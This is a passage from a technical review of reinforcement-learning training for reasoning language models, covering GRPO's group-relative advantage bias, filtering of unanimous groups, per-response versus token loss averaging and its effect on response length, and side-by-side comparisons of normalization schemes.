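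In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use a model's real mistakes as starting points for training. They sampled 128 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and selected the 2,147 problems that it solved 121 to 127 times. For each one, they cut off a wrong response at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained it to continue from there. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems and 44.0% after training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty. The model became better at recovering from a bad start but slightly worse at continuing from a good one. Adding the problems it had not yet mastered to the training set reduced the average to 42.3%,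 so the method doesn't combine easily with ordinary data.

### The claim that group-relative advantages are biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that the groups that remain after silent ones drop out give a distorted picture. Let $\hat p$ be the group's mean reward and $S$ the event that the group is mixed. The estimated advantage of a response is $r - \hat p$, and its true advantage is $r - p$. Their main theorem says that the average error among mixed groups is

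$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\hat p)-(r-p)\mid S\big] = p - \mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid S]\;\begin{cases} <0 & \text{if } p<\tfrac12,\\ =0 & \text{if } p=\tfrac12,\\ >0 & \text{if } p>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

For example, a mixed group of eight has at least one correct response, so its mean is at least 0.125. If the policy solves the prompt 5% of the time, the baseline is too high in every mixed group and averages 0.149 instead of 0.05. A corollary is that correct answers to hard prompts have advantages that are too small on average, and wrong answers to easy prompts have advantages that aren't negative enough.

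Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct answer to the 5% prompt would have an advantage of 4.36. With the mean and standard deviation of a group of eight, its advantage can't exceed 2.65 and averages 2.35.

The proposed correction keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's overall accuracy and multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\, e^{\pm|\hat p - C|}.$$

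The sign is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones on prompts with below-average accuracy, and the reverse on prompts with above-average accuracy. If $C$ is 0.6, $\lambda$ is 1 and one response in a group of eight is correct, the correction multiplies that response's advantage by 1.61 and those of the wrong responses by 0.62. Yang, Chen and colleagues prove that this reduces the error within mixed groups when $\lambda$ is in a suitable range, but that range depends on the prompt and the response, whereas $\lambda$ is a constant.

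They added the correction to GRPO, DAPO and a related algorithm called GSPO, and trained three models with each. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points on five mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two coding benchmarks. With GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mathematics average rose from 46.5 to 48.7. On MATH500, one of the mathematics benchmarks, nearly all the improvement was on the hardest problems.

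### Does the bias reach the gradient?

The theorem is correct, but it leaves out the silent groups, and Yang, Chen and colleagues themselves state that the estimate has no average error when those are included. For a prompt with a 5% success rate and groups of eight, the average advantages are:

| | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
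| Wrong response | −0.05 | −0.145 | −0.044 |

Each number in the last column is 7/8 of the true advantage. This factor comes from including a response's own reward in the group mean and is the same for every prompt. It accounts for almost all of the shortfall for correct answers to this prompt, because a group with a correct answer is almost never unanimous. Wrong answers have advantages about three times too negative in mixed groups, which offsets their zero advantage in unanimous groups.

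The same accounting works for the gradient. Let $\hat g_x$ be the leave-one-out estimate from one group of responses to prompt $x$, without the division, and let $q_x$ be the probability that the group is mixed. Silent groups contribute zero, so the true gradient $\nabla_\theta p_x$ equals $q_x$ times the average estimate from mixed groups, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_x \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{\nabla_\theta p_x}{q_x}.$$

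For the 5% prompt, $q_x$ is 0.34, so the average update from a mixed group is about three times the true gradient. Hard prompts that pass the filter change the policy more than they would if unanimous groups were also counted, even though their correct answers look underrated.

Now suppose that the program replaces silent groups with randomly drawn prompts, as DAPO does. Prompt $x$ then fills any given place in the batch with probability $q_x / \sum_z q_z$, where the sum runs over all prompts. The expected update from that place is

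$$\sum_x \frac{q_x}{\sum_z q_z}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta p_x}{q_x} = \frac{\sum_x \nabla_\theta p_x}{\sum_z q_z}.$$

The factor $q_x$ cancels, and the filter only makes the whole update longer. On Big-Math with groups of eight, the update would be about 1.8 times as long, but Adam's rescaling mostly removes this difference. Okonkwo and colleagues prove the equivalent result for GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation.

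DAPO's filter fills more of the batch with prompts of medium difficulty, but it doesn't shift the objective, because the hard prompts that remain have proportionally larger expected updates. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues instead that the filter biases training toward medium-difficulty prompts. The paper correctly notes that the filter does nothing to find more correct answers to hard prompts, and it proposes sampling more responses to them.

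If the program keeps the division by the standard deviation, the filter still changes only the scale of GRPO's expected update, but that update doesn't follow the gradient of the average success rate even without the filter. For the prompt with a 5% success rate, a correct answer's normalized advantage is 2.35, which is 54% of the large-group limit of 4.36. Bay and Yearick found the same shortfall.

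The argument also fails if the filter discards mixed groups, because those groups contribute gradients. *ReNCE* (2026) uses only groups in which at least half the responses are wrong, and permanently removes prompts with a success rate above 80%, which shifts training toward harder prompts. Choosing replacement prompts non-randomly changes the objective too. Okonkwo and colleagues do this deliberately, with a sampler that favors prompts near a target difficulty. It beat DAPO's filter by about a point while generating 48% to 57% fewer responses. In ordinary GRPO, a separate KL penalty still applies to unanimous groups, so discarding them stops the penalty from restraining the policy on prompts that it always or never solves.

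Yang, Chen and colleagues' correction is therefore better understood as a new set of difficulty weights. Applied to undivided advantages with $C = 0.6$, it makes a prompt with a 5% success rate count about 1.5 times as much as one at 60%, although the two counted equally before. Their accuracy gains suggest that this weighting helps, but don't show that the original gradient was biased. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) emphasizes hard prompts more directly, by amplifying the advantages of correct responses to those that pass DAPO's filter.

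### Groups of two

With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the information about which one scored higher. As shown earlier, this can change the objective badly when rewards are graded, but it is harmless when rewards are 0 or 1. A mixed pair then has advantages of 1 and −1 with the division and 0.5 and −0.5 without it, so the division doubles the advantages for every prompt. GRPO with groups of two therefore follows the gradient of the average success rate, and the dispute over difficulty weights does not apply.

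Such small groups are often silent. At a success rate of 5%, both responses are wrong in 90% of pairs, while all 16 are wrong in 44% of groups of 16. But 16 responses make eight pairs, which yield 0.76 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.56 from a single group of 16, so a high silent rate doesn't by itself mean that pairs waste more responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes experiments from the paper "It Takes Two" in which groups of two matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. The guide explains this by comparing GRPO to DPO, which also learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and says that the extra pairs in a larger group dilute the signal. Averaging over more pairs should reduce noise, though, so a more likely advantage of small groups is that the same number of responses covers more prompts.

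### When a reward depends on the rest of the group

Groups of two fail in a different way if a response's reward depends on the other responses. Developers use such rewards to keep a policy's answers varied, for example by adding a bonus for being different from the rest of the group. The leave-one-out proof no longer applies, because changing one response also changes the rewards that form its baseline. Suppose that two responses have quality scores $f_1$ and $f_2$ and share a bonus $d$ for being different from each other. Their difference in reward is

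$$(f_1 + d) - (f_2 + d) = f_1 - f_2,$$

so the bonus never reaches the gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation can't bring it back.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves a general version of this. The correct gradient credits a response for the reward it adds to the others in its group. GRPO without the division instead subtracts $1/(G-1)$ of that amount, so a response gets more credit when it lowers the others' rewards. A bonus based on pairs of responses keeps only a fraction $\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$ of its proper weight relative to quality. That fraction is zero for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it stays below 1/2 for any group size.

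The paper tested this on survey questions, training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would. The reward was designed to reproduce the country's full range of opinion by favoring popular answers and penalizing matches with the other responses. With groups of two, the penalty cancels, leaving only the reward for popularity. The squared error against the real distribution of answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 with GRPO and 0.51 with the division, because the policy nearly always gave the majority answer. Larger groups reduced the error only to 0.18.

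The proposed fix, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group. If $R$ is the total reward of the group and $R_{-i}$ is the total recomputed without response $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = R - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R_{-i}.$$

Since $R_{-i}$ doesn't depend on response $i$, it is a valid baseline. A group of two leaves only one response for the recomputation, so the program estimates the baseline from that response and the rest of the batch. With groups of two, Team-GRPO reduced the error on the survey questions to 0.08. On open-ended prompts, the reward was quality multiplied by a bonus for variety. GRPO with groups of two reduced the number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.3 to 2.7, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. Single answers scored higher for quality with GRPO (9.0 compared with 8.5) because the policy had learned to repeat its best answer.

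## Do these choices make responses longer?

Policies often write longer responses as they train on mathematics problems. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from a base model with GRPO. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that a bias in GRPO's formula might explain some of the growth in its responses, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully.

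GRPO's length bias comes from averaging the loss over the tokens of each response. This divides the loss by the response's token count, which changes the weight of long responses relative to short ones for the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but that is the same for every response to a prompt, so it changes the weight of the whole prompt.

### How the division favors long failures

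Let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in response $i$ and $A_i$ its advantage. Without clipping, GRPO's update for a group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

The ordinary policy gradient does not divide by the response length $T_i$, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, not their average. With the division, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 1/1,000 on each token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but 1/4,000 if it is 4,000 tokens long. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly.

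The effect on the objective follows from treating $1/T$ as part of the reward. Let $p$ be the current success rate on a prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. Up to a constant factor, the expected update is then the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{T}\right],$$

with $p$ held fixed. A correct response has an effective reward of $(1-p)/T$ and a wrong one $-p/T$. At a success rate of 50%, lengthening a wrong answer from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens raises its effective reward from −0.0005 to −0.000125, while lengthening a correct answer in the same way lowers its reward from 0.0005 to 0.000125. The baseline is no longer harmless either. Because $1/T$ depends on the response, subtracting $p$ adds $-p\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]$ to the expected gradient, and this term favors longer responses.

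This doesn't mean that all responses should grow. Correct responses occur with probability $p$ and have an effective reward proportional to $1-p$, while wrong responses occur with probability $1-p$ and have an effective reward proportional to $p$. Correct and wrong responses therefore have the same total weight at any success rate. If they are equally long, lengthening both by the same proportion doesn't improve the objective, and if the wrong ones are already longer, it lowers the objective. The division can lengthen responses overall only if the policy can lengthen wrong responses separately, for example by continuing to write after an attempt has gone wrong.

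### The PPO code and the Dr. GRPO runs

Liu and colleagues also found this division in code for PPO, whose objective they write as a sum over tokens. All five open-source programs they checked (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided the loss by response length. The developers of SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had seen responses grow under PPO, but because their code had the same bias as GRPO, their results don't rule out that bias as the cause.

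Averaging the loss over a response's tokens is older than GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the practice came from pretraining code. Pretraining packs text into contexts of a fixed length, so the average divides every loss by the same number. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides each response's loss by its length, which varies.

Dr. GRPO replaces the token count with a constant, such as the maximum response length. Any other constant would give the same gradient direction. Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from the MATH dataset. Responses grew along with the reward under both methods. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's growth had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the two methods had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. A Llama-3.2-3B model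 with extra pretraining on mathematics showed the same contrast in length.

These runs removed both divisions at once, so they don't show which one mattered. Dividing by the standard deviation could affect length indirectly by giving more weight to prompts on which longer answers do better. However, when Mistral trained its Magistral model, it found that the choice of advantage normalization did not affect length growth.

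### Ways to average the loss

The main alternatives differ in what they divide by. Suppose that a batch contains a hard prompt and an easy one, each with one correct and one wrong response, so that every advantage is 1 or −1. The table gives the size of the weight on each token, scaled so that a token in the correct answer to the hard prompt counts as 1:

| Divisor | Hard, correct (1,000 tokens) | Hard, wrong (4,000 tokens) | Easy, correct (500 tokens) | Easy, wrong (500 tokens) |
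|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the response | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens in the group | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens in the batch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the group's total token count, as *DAPO*'s formula does, treats all tokens for one prompt equally but gives more weight to prompts with short responses. It also keeps part of the original bias, because the total includes the response's own tokens. If the wrong answer to the hard prompt grows from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, its penalty per token falls from 1/2,000 to 1/5,000, a factor of 2.5 instead of 4. Larger groups weaken this effect, and dividing by the total for a large batch nearly removes it, so the result is almost the same as dividing by a constant. The batch total does rise as responses get longer, but Adam compensates for such slow changes.

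Some writers regard token averaging as the biased choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that token averaging gives long responses more influence, recommends averaging within each response first, and describes Dr. GRPO as a correction for this influence. That description reverses what Liu and colleagues proposed. *EviRover* (2026), which trains agents, argues that token averaging undoes the centering of advantages whenever length is correlated with reward. For the hard prompt, for example, the two advantages sum to zero, but the positive weights add up to 1,000 and the negative ones to 4,000.

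A constant divisor gives every token the same weight, so longer responses get more total weight. This adds noise to the policy gradient but doesn't bias it, because the policy gradient applies the full advantage to every token. If the gradients of different tokens are orthogonal and similar in size, a 4,000-token response adds four times as much variance as a 1,000-token response with a constant divisor, and a quarter as much with per-response averaging. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting a noisier gradient in exchange for less bias.

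### Runs that change only the averaging

*DAPO* kept the division by the standard deviation when it switched from per-response to token averaging, so its comparison separates the effect of that division from the effect of dividing by response length better than the Dr. GRPO runs do. *DAPO* reports that per-response averaging led to an unhealthy rise in length and in entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. It attributes this to long samples full of gibberish and repetition, which per-response averaging barely penalizes. Token averaging made length grow more steadily but raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42.

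Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, also kept the division by the standard deviation of rewards while comparing per-response averaging with token averaging. With per-response averaging, training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base was unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones, as the formula predicts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 trained stably with both methods. Early in training with token averaging, the standard deviation of response lengths within a prompt was 110% of the mean for the first model and 45% for the second. Dividing by response length has little effect when lengths vary little, so per-response averaging can matter much more for some models than for others.

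This may help explain a result from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They trained base and aligned (already post-trained) versions of Qwen3-8B. With token averaging, the base model improved faster and reached higher peak accuracy, especially on hard data. The aligned model gained little from it and usually did better with per-response averaging. Their own explanation is that aligned models already reason well and don't need every token to count equally. They reported accuracy but not length for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether token averaging makes responses longer.

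Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, found a similar split between Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and Qwen3-1.7B, an aligned one. They changed only the averaging and trained each model on two datasets for 500 steps. Token averaging had the higher peak score in three of the four comparisons, by at most 1.3 percentage points. At the last step, it was 1.2 points ahead in one comparison and 0.8 to 2.7 points behind in the other three, including both with Qwen3-1.7B. They suggest that token averaging does better when response lengths vary widely, and per-response averaging does better when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones.

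The response lengths alone explain why the loss stayed well above zero under token averaging, which they cite as evidence of bias. Before the policy changes, the loss for the hard prompt is $(4{,}000-1{,}000)/5{,}000 = 0.6$ because the wrong answer is longer. The value of the loss doesn't show whether its gradient points in the right direction.

Their proposed compromise averages over the tokens of correct and wrong responses separately, then weights each average by its number of responses. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but it doesn't remove the incentive for long wrong responses. With one correct and one wrong response, it is identical to per-response averaging. In larger groups, the penalty per token still shrinks if all the wrong responses get longer together.

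### When removing the division makes responses longer

The bias can also shorten responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Its gradient also contains $1/T$, and they removed this factor by multiplying each response's loss by its length. Responses then became longer, the opposite of what happened with Dr. GRPO:

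| Model | Average tokens with $1/T$ | Average tokens without $1/T$ | Average accuracy with $1/T$ | Average accuracy without $1/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

They attribute this to GSPO's clipping, which removes more wrong responses than correct ones from the update. Correct responses then dominate, and the division favors shorter ones among them. This fits the effective rewards above, in which the two pressures are equal only if positive and negative advantages balance.

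They also argue that in GRPO, high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. Centering within each group should largely prevent that, because the advantages sum to zero at any accuracy. The argument applies better to PPO when its advantages are mostly positive or mostly negative. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that when PPO averages the loss over each response, negative rewards favor longer responses and positive rewards favor shorter ones.

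*Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, moved in the opposite direction from *DAPO*. Its first stage of reinforcement learning used token averaging, and its second used per-response averaging to stop uncontrolled growth in length. *Ring-Zero* reports that the second stage was very stable and that accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 88.1% to 92.5%. But the second stage also dropped the KL penalty and started from a newly fine-tuned model, so the change in averaging may not have caused these results.

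GRPO does not always lengthen responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove response length almost to zero, because the policy could earn the reward with short answers and no reasoning.

### Other causes of longer responses

The simplest alternative explanation is that longer reasoning solves more problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) raised the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000 partway through training. Within 500 steps, the average response grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. If dividing by response length were the only cause of growth, correct answers should have become shorter.

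These choices don't seem to be why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer. Liu and colleagues compared its answers to 500 MATH questions with those of its base model. The average correct answer had grown from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. The trained model's correct answers include harder questions, which probably accounts for some of their growth. Still, dividing the loss by response length can't easily explain why correct answers grew as much as wrong ones.

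When only wrong answers get longer, the cause is also unclear. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lengthened wrong responses while correct ones stayed about the same length. The paper attributes this to dividing by length. But the number of wrong responses fell during training, and those that remained may have come from harder questions, which tend to have longer answers. The choice of training prompts can distort length curves similarly. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the average length in a batch depended on the prompt selection method, and notes that responses to unsolvable problems often run close to the token limit.

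Tracking a fixed set of questions avoids this problem. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tracked questions that it already solved at least 87.5% of the time. Accuracy on them hardly changed, but the responses kept getting longer and more repetitive. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) likewise found that responses grew longer on questions the policy always answered correctly. Every response to such a question has zero advantage, so dividing by length or standard deviation has no effect. The growth must come from training on other prompts, which changes the shared parameters.

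Harder training data made responses to easy questions longer. After 400 steps, responses to questions that were easy before training were 43% longer than the shortest average length at which the model still met the accuracy threshold. Training only on hard prompts raised this excess to 54%, with the same overall gain in accuracy. This is evidence that training on hard problems leads to longer reasoning on all problems, but it doesn't rule out length division as a cause. Length division could favor long failures on the hard prompts, and the model could then write longer responses to other prompts too.

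Settings unrelated to the reward can even reverse the trend in length. Nohara and colleagues initially took 16 gradient steps on each batch of responses when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and responses became shorter while test scores fell. When they took one step on each of several smaller batches, responses grew throughout training and scores stayed stable. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that leaving truncated responses out of the loss made responses longer with a 20,000-token limit and shorter with an 8,000-token limit.

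Token averaging doesn't prevent excess length either. In Nohara and colleagues' main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with token averaging and no length penalty wrote more than 12,000 tokens per response on AIME 2024 and answered 19.5% correctly. With a length penalty, it wrote about 6,600 tokens per response and answered 24.7% correctly.

To separate these causes, a developer could train four versions of the same policy, with and without each of the two divisions, replacing the token count with a constant in the versions without length division. All four would need the same prompts, token limits and number of updates per batch. The developer would then measure the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately on a fixed set of questions. If length division affects response length, it should make wrong answers longer and correct answers shorter on the same question. If longer reasoning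 is useful, correct answers should get longer as accuracy rises, even with the constant divisor, and cutting them short should lower accuracy.

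## What side-by-side training runs show

Most direct comparisons of normalization schemes come from training on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, where the choice of divisor usually changes accuracy by a few points or less. Several careful comparisons show no difference, and the rest differ on which divisor is best. The larger gaps appear mostly with graded rewards and in agent training.

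### Comparisons that end in a tie

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, compares dividing advantages by the standard deviation of a minibatch, dividing by each group's own, and not dividing. Neither benchmark scores nor response lengths differed significantly, and Mistral kept the minibatch version. Mistral's filtering of the training data limited how much the choice could matter. It had sampled 16 solutions to each problem and discarded problems the model never solved or solved too often, and it also removed groups whose solutions all earned the same reward from every batch. If the remaining success rates lay between 20% and 80%, the true standard deviations would lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and dividing by them would change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a quarter.

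The rewards depended on more than correctness, though. A correct answer earned 0.9, the required format 0.1 and a consistent language another 0.1, and a response close to the token limit lost up to 0.1. A group of correct answers could therefore differ by only 0.1, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would make that difference about as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a mixed group. Either such groups were rare or the amplification did little harm.

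Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the same three-way comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each step used 48 mathematics problems with 16 responses to each, and the reward was 1 or −1. Each run took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or more than 2,000 steps. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems to estimate each method's performance ceiling and how efficiently the method approaches it. All three schemes performed similarly. They chose the batch standard deviation because they considered it theoretically sound and "marginally better."

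Khatri and colleagues then built a full recipe around it and tested each component by reverting it to the original choice, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run. For normalization, the original choice was each prompt's own standard deviation. No single reversion changed the ceiling much. Three runs of the identical recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. For comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their earlier tests. Hu and colleagues cite this work as independent support for dividing by the batch standard deviation, but the support is weak because the preference was marginal.

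A much smaller experiment also found little. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K for 80 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight responses to each. Hou tried four variants of GRPO with two random seeds each:

- a constant in place of the response length
- Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by standard deviation
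- a version that drops the baseline as well
- division by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation

The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Hou concludes that the differences between variants are within seed noise. That is a little too strong for the whole set, because the full range is wider than any gap between seeds, but it fits the comparison between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for a run of standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO also replaces the response length with a constant, so even this small lead may not come from removing the standard deviation.

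The learning rate mattered far more. Tripling it made accuracy peak at 47.8% and then fall to 37.2%. When it was cut to less than a third, accuracy was 45.4% and still rising when the run ended.

### Gains from each prompt's own standard deviation

Ge and colleagues report the clearest advantage for GRPO's original divisor. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, split into easy and hard questions, with 64 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and three seeds. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Every scheme subtracted the group mean, so only the divisor differed.

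For the first 100 steps the schemes performed alike. By step 300, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation was ahead of subtracting the mean alone by about 3 points on the easy questions and 7 on the hard ones. The gap then narrowed. Final accuracies at step 500, with standard deviations across seeds, were:

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
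| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The gaps between the first and last rows are 2.6 to 5 times their standard errors, so they are probably real, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The lead over the batch divisor on hard questions is less certain, at 1.8 standard errors. The learning rate is unlikely to explain the gaps. Ge and colleagues tried five rates for each scheme and reported every scheme at the rate that worked best for plain mean subtraction, which should favor the last row if anything. They say the results were qualitatively similar when each scheme used its own best rate.

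They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two settings. In the first, they trained it on the harder levels of the MATH dataset and tested it on AMC competition problems. After 400 steps, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation scored about 2 points higher than dividing by the batch's and about 6 points higher than not dividing. They ran each scheme only once, and the test was small, with scores that fluctuated between checkpoints.

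In the second setting, the model trained on 256 MATH problems of all difficulty levels and already solved 68% of them at the start. Averaged over the last three evaluations and three seeds, accuracy on those same problems was 85.9% when dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, 85.4% when dividing by the batch's and 86.1% without dividing. These differences are too small to separate the three methods, given a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds. IS-GRPO, which draws prompts with varied rewards more often, reached 87.1%. Its lead over plain mean subtraction was largest after 50 steps, at 3.5 points, when it had sampled every problem once and largely stopped drawing the solved ones. On a mostly solved training set, the choice of prompts seems to matter more than the choice of divisor.

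### Gains from a batch divisor

Liu, Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their work on reinforcement-learning tricks. They trained the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard problems, with 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Both methods subtracted the group mean, but dividing by the batch standard deviation gave higher accuracy than dividing by each group's own.

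Their explanation is that the batch standard deviation prevents excessive updates by shrinking the gradients. This is doubtful for the easy problems, where they also report that the standard deviation of the rewards quickly fell low. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is at least 0.33. The standard deviation of a whole batch's raw rewards is below that once accuracy exceeds 87.5%. From then on, dividing by the batch standard deviation makes every advantage larger than dividing by the group standard deviation would.

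In another experiment, they removed the division from normalization over the whole batch. This improved accuracy after training on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. They connect the result to the difficulty bias that the Dr. GRPO paper describes, but a divisor shared by the whole batch can't favor one prompt over another. The experiment is evidence about the overall size of the updates and provides little evidence about GRPO's per-prompt weights. All these results are shown as smoothed curves, with shaded bands for how much accuracy fluctuated during training, not how much repeated runs differed.

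Hu and colleagues also favor the batch divisor, in experiments with REINFORCE++:

| Task | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, the 30 training questions | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| AIME 2025, sixteen attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2024 after training on MATH | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| AMC 2023 after training on MATH | 59.22 | 60.47 |
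| MATH-500 after training on MATH | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools | 22.58 | 24.10 |

The first three rows are the overfitting test. GRPO had learned its 30 questions more thoroughly, so a fair test would compare the two policies at equal training accuracy. The 0.4 is also odd, because AIME 2025 has 30 questions and solving one of them within sixteen attempts would give 3.3%, unless the figure averages many evaluations.

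In every row but the last, REINFORCE++ normalizes over the batch without subtracting a group mean, so its baseline and its divisor both differ from GRPO's. The tool-use experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, is closer to a controlled comparison because both methods subtract the group mean, though they still estimate the KL penalty differently. Most of REINFORCE++'s 1.5-point lead comes from one of the five benchmarks, AIME 2025, on which it scored 27.2 and GRPO scored 21.9. GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024.

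A result from DLER, a 2025 paper on length penalties, also favors the batch divisor. When training cut off long responses, accuracy declined with group normalization but stayed stable with batch normalization.

### Training with a learned reward model

Few of these comparisons use a reward model, although the arbitrary offsets and scales of reward models motivated much of this work. In their main experiment with one, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. On a benchmark of difficult chat requests, GRPO scored 46.8 when trained with four responses per prompt, and REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 when trained with one. If both went through the 20,000 training prompts equally often, REINFORCE++ generated only a quarter as many responses. It also drifted less from the original policy.

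In the same experiment, RLOO with four responses per prompt scored 44.6, 2.2 points below GRPO, though the paper doesn't discuss this comparison. The two methods have equivalent baselines, so the most obvious difference is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. This would suggest that the division can help with a learned reward model. But it may have helped by weakening the KL penalty, since GRPO's KL divergence rose quickly. A proper test would adjust the KL weight until both policies had moved equally far from the original, then compare their scores.

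### Graded rewards from other sources

Results with other graded rewards mostly favor not dividing by the group's standard deviation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to report confidence scores that match their internal uncertainty. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores for faithfulness, accuracy, calibration and format. They dropped the division and call the result "empirically stronger." Weng and colleagues reached the same view after their diagnostic run on open-ended tasks.

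The difference is small or absent on some tasks. In the survey experiment in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, the squared error with groups of four was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares the two on simulated control problems at several batch sizes. Average scores were within 0.003 except in one version of a pendulum task, where the runs with the division scored lower. The recommendation model discussed earlier did slightly better with the group divisor even when its reward was a share of votes.

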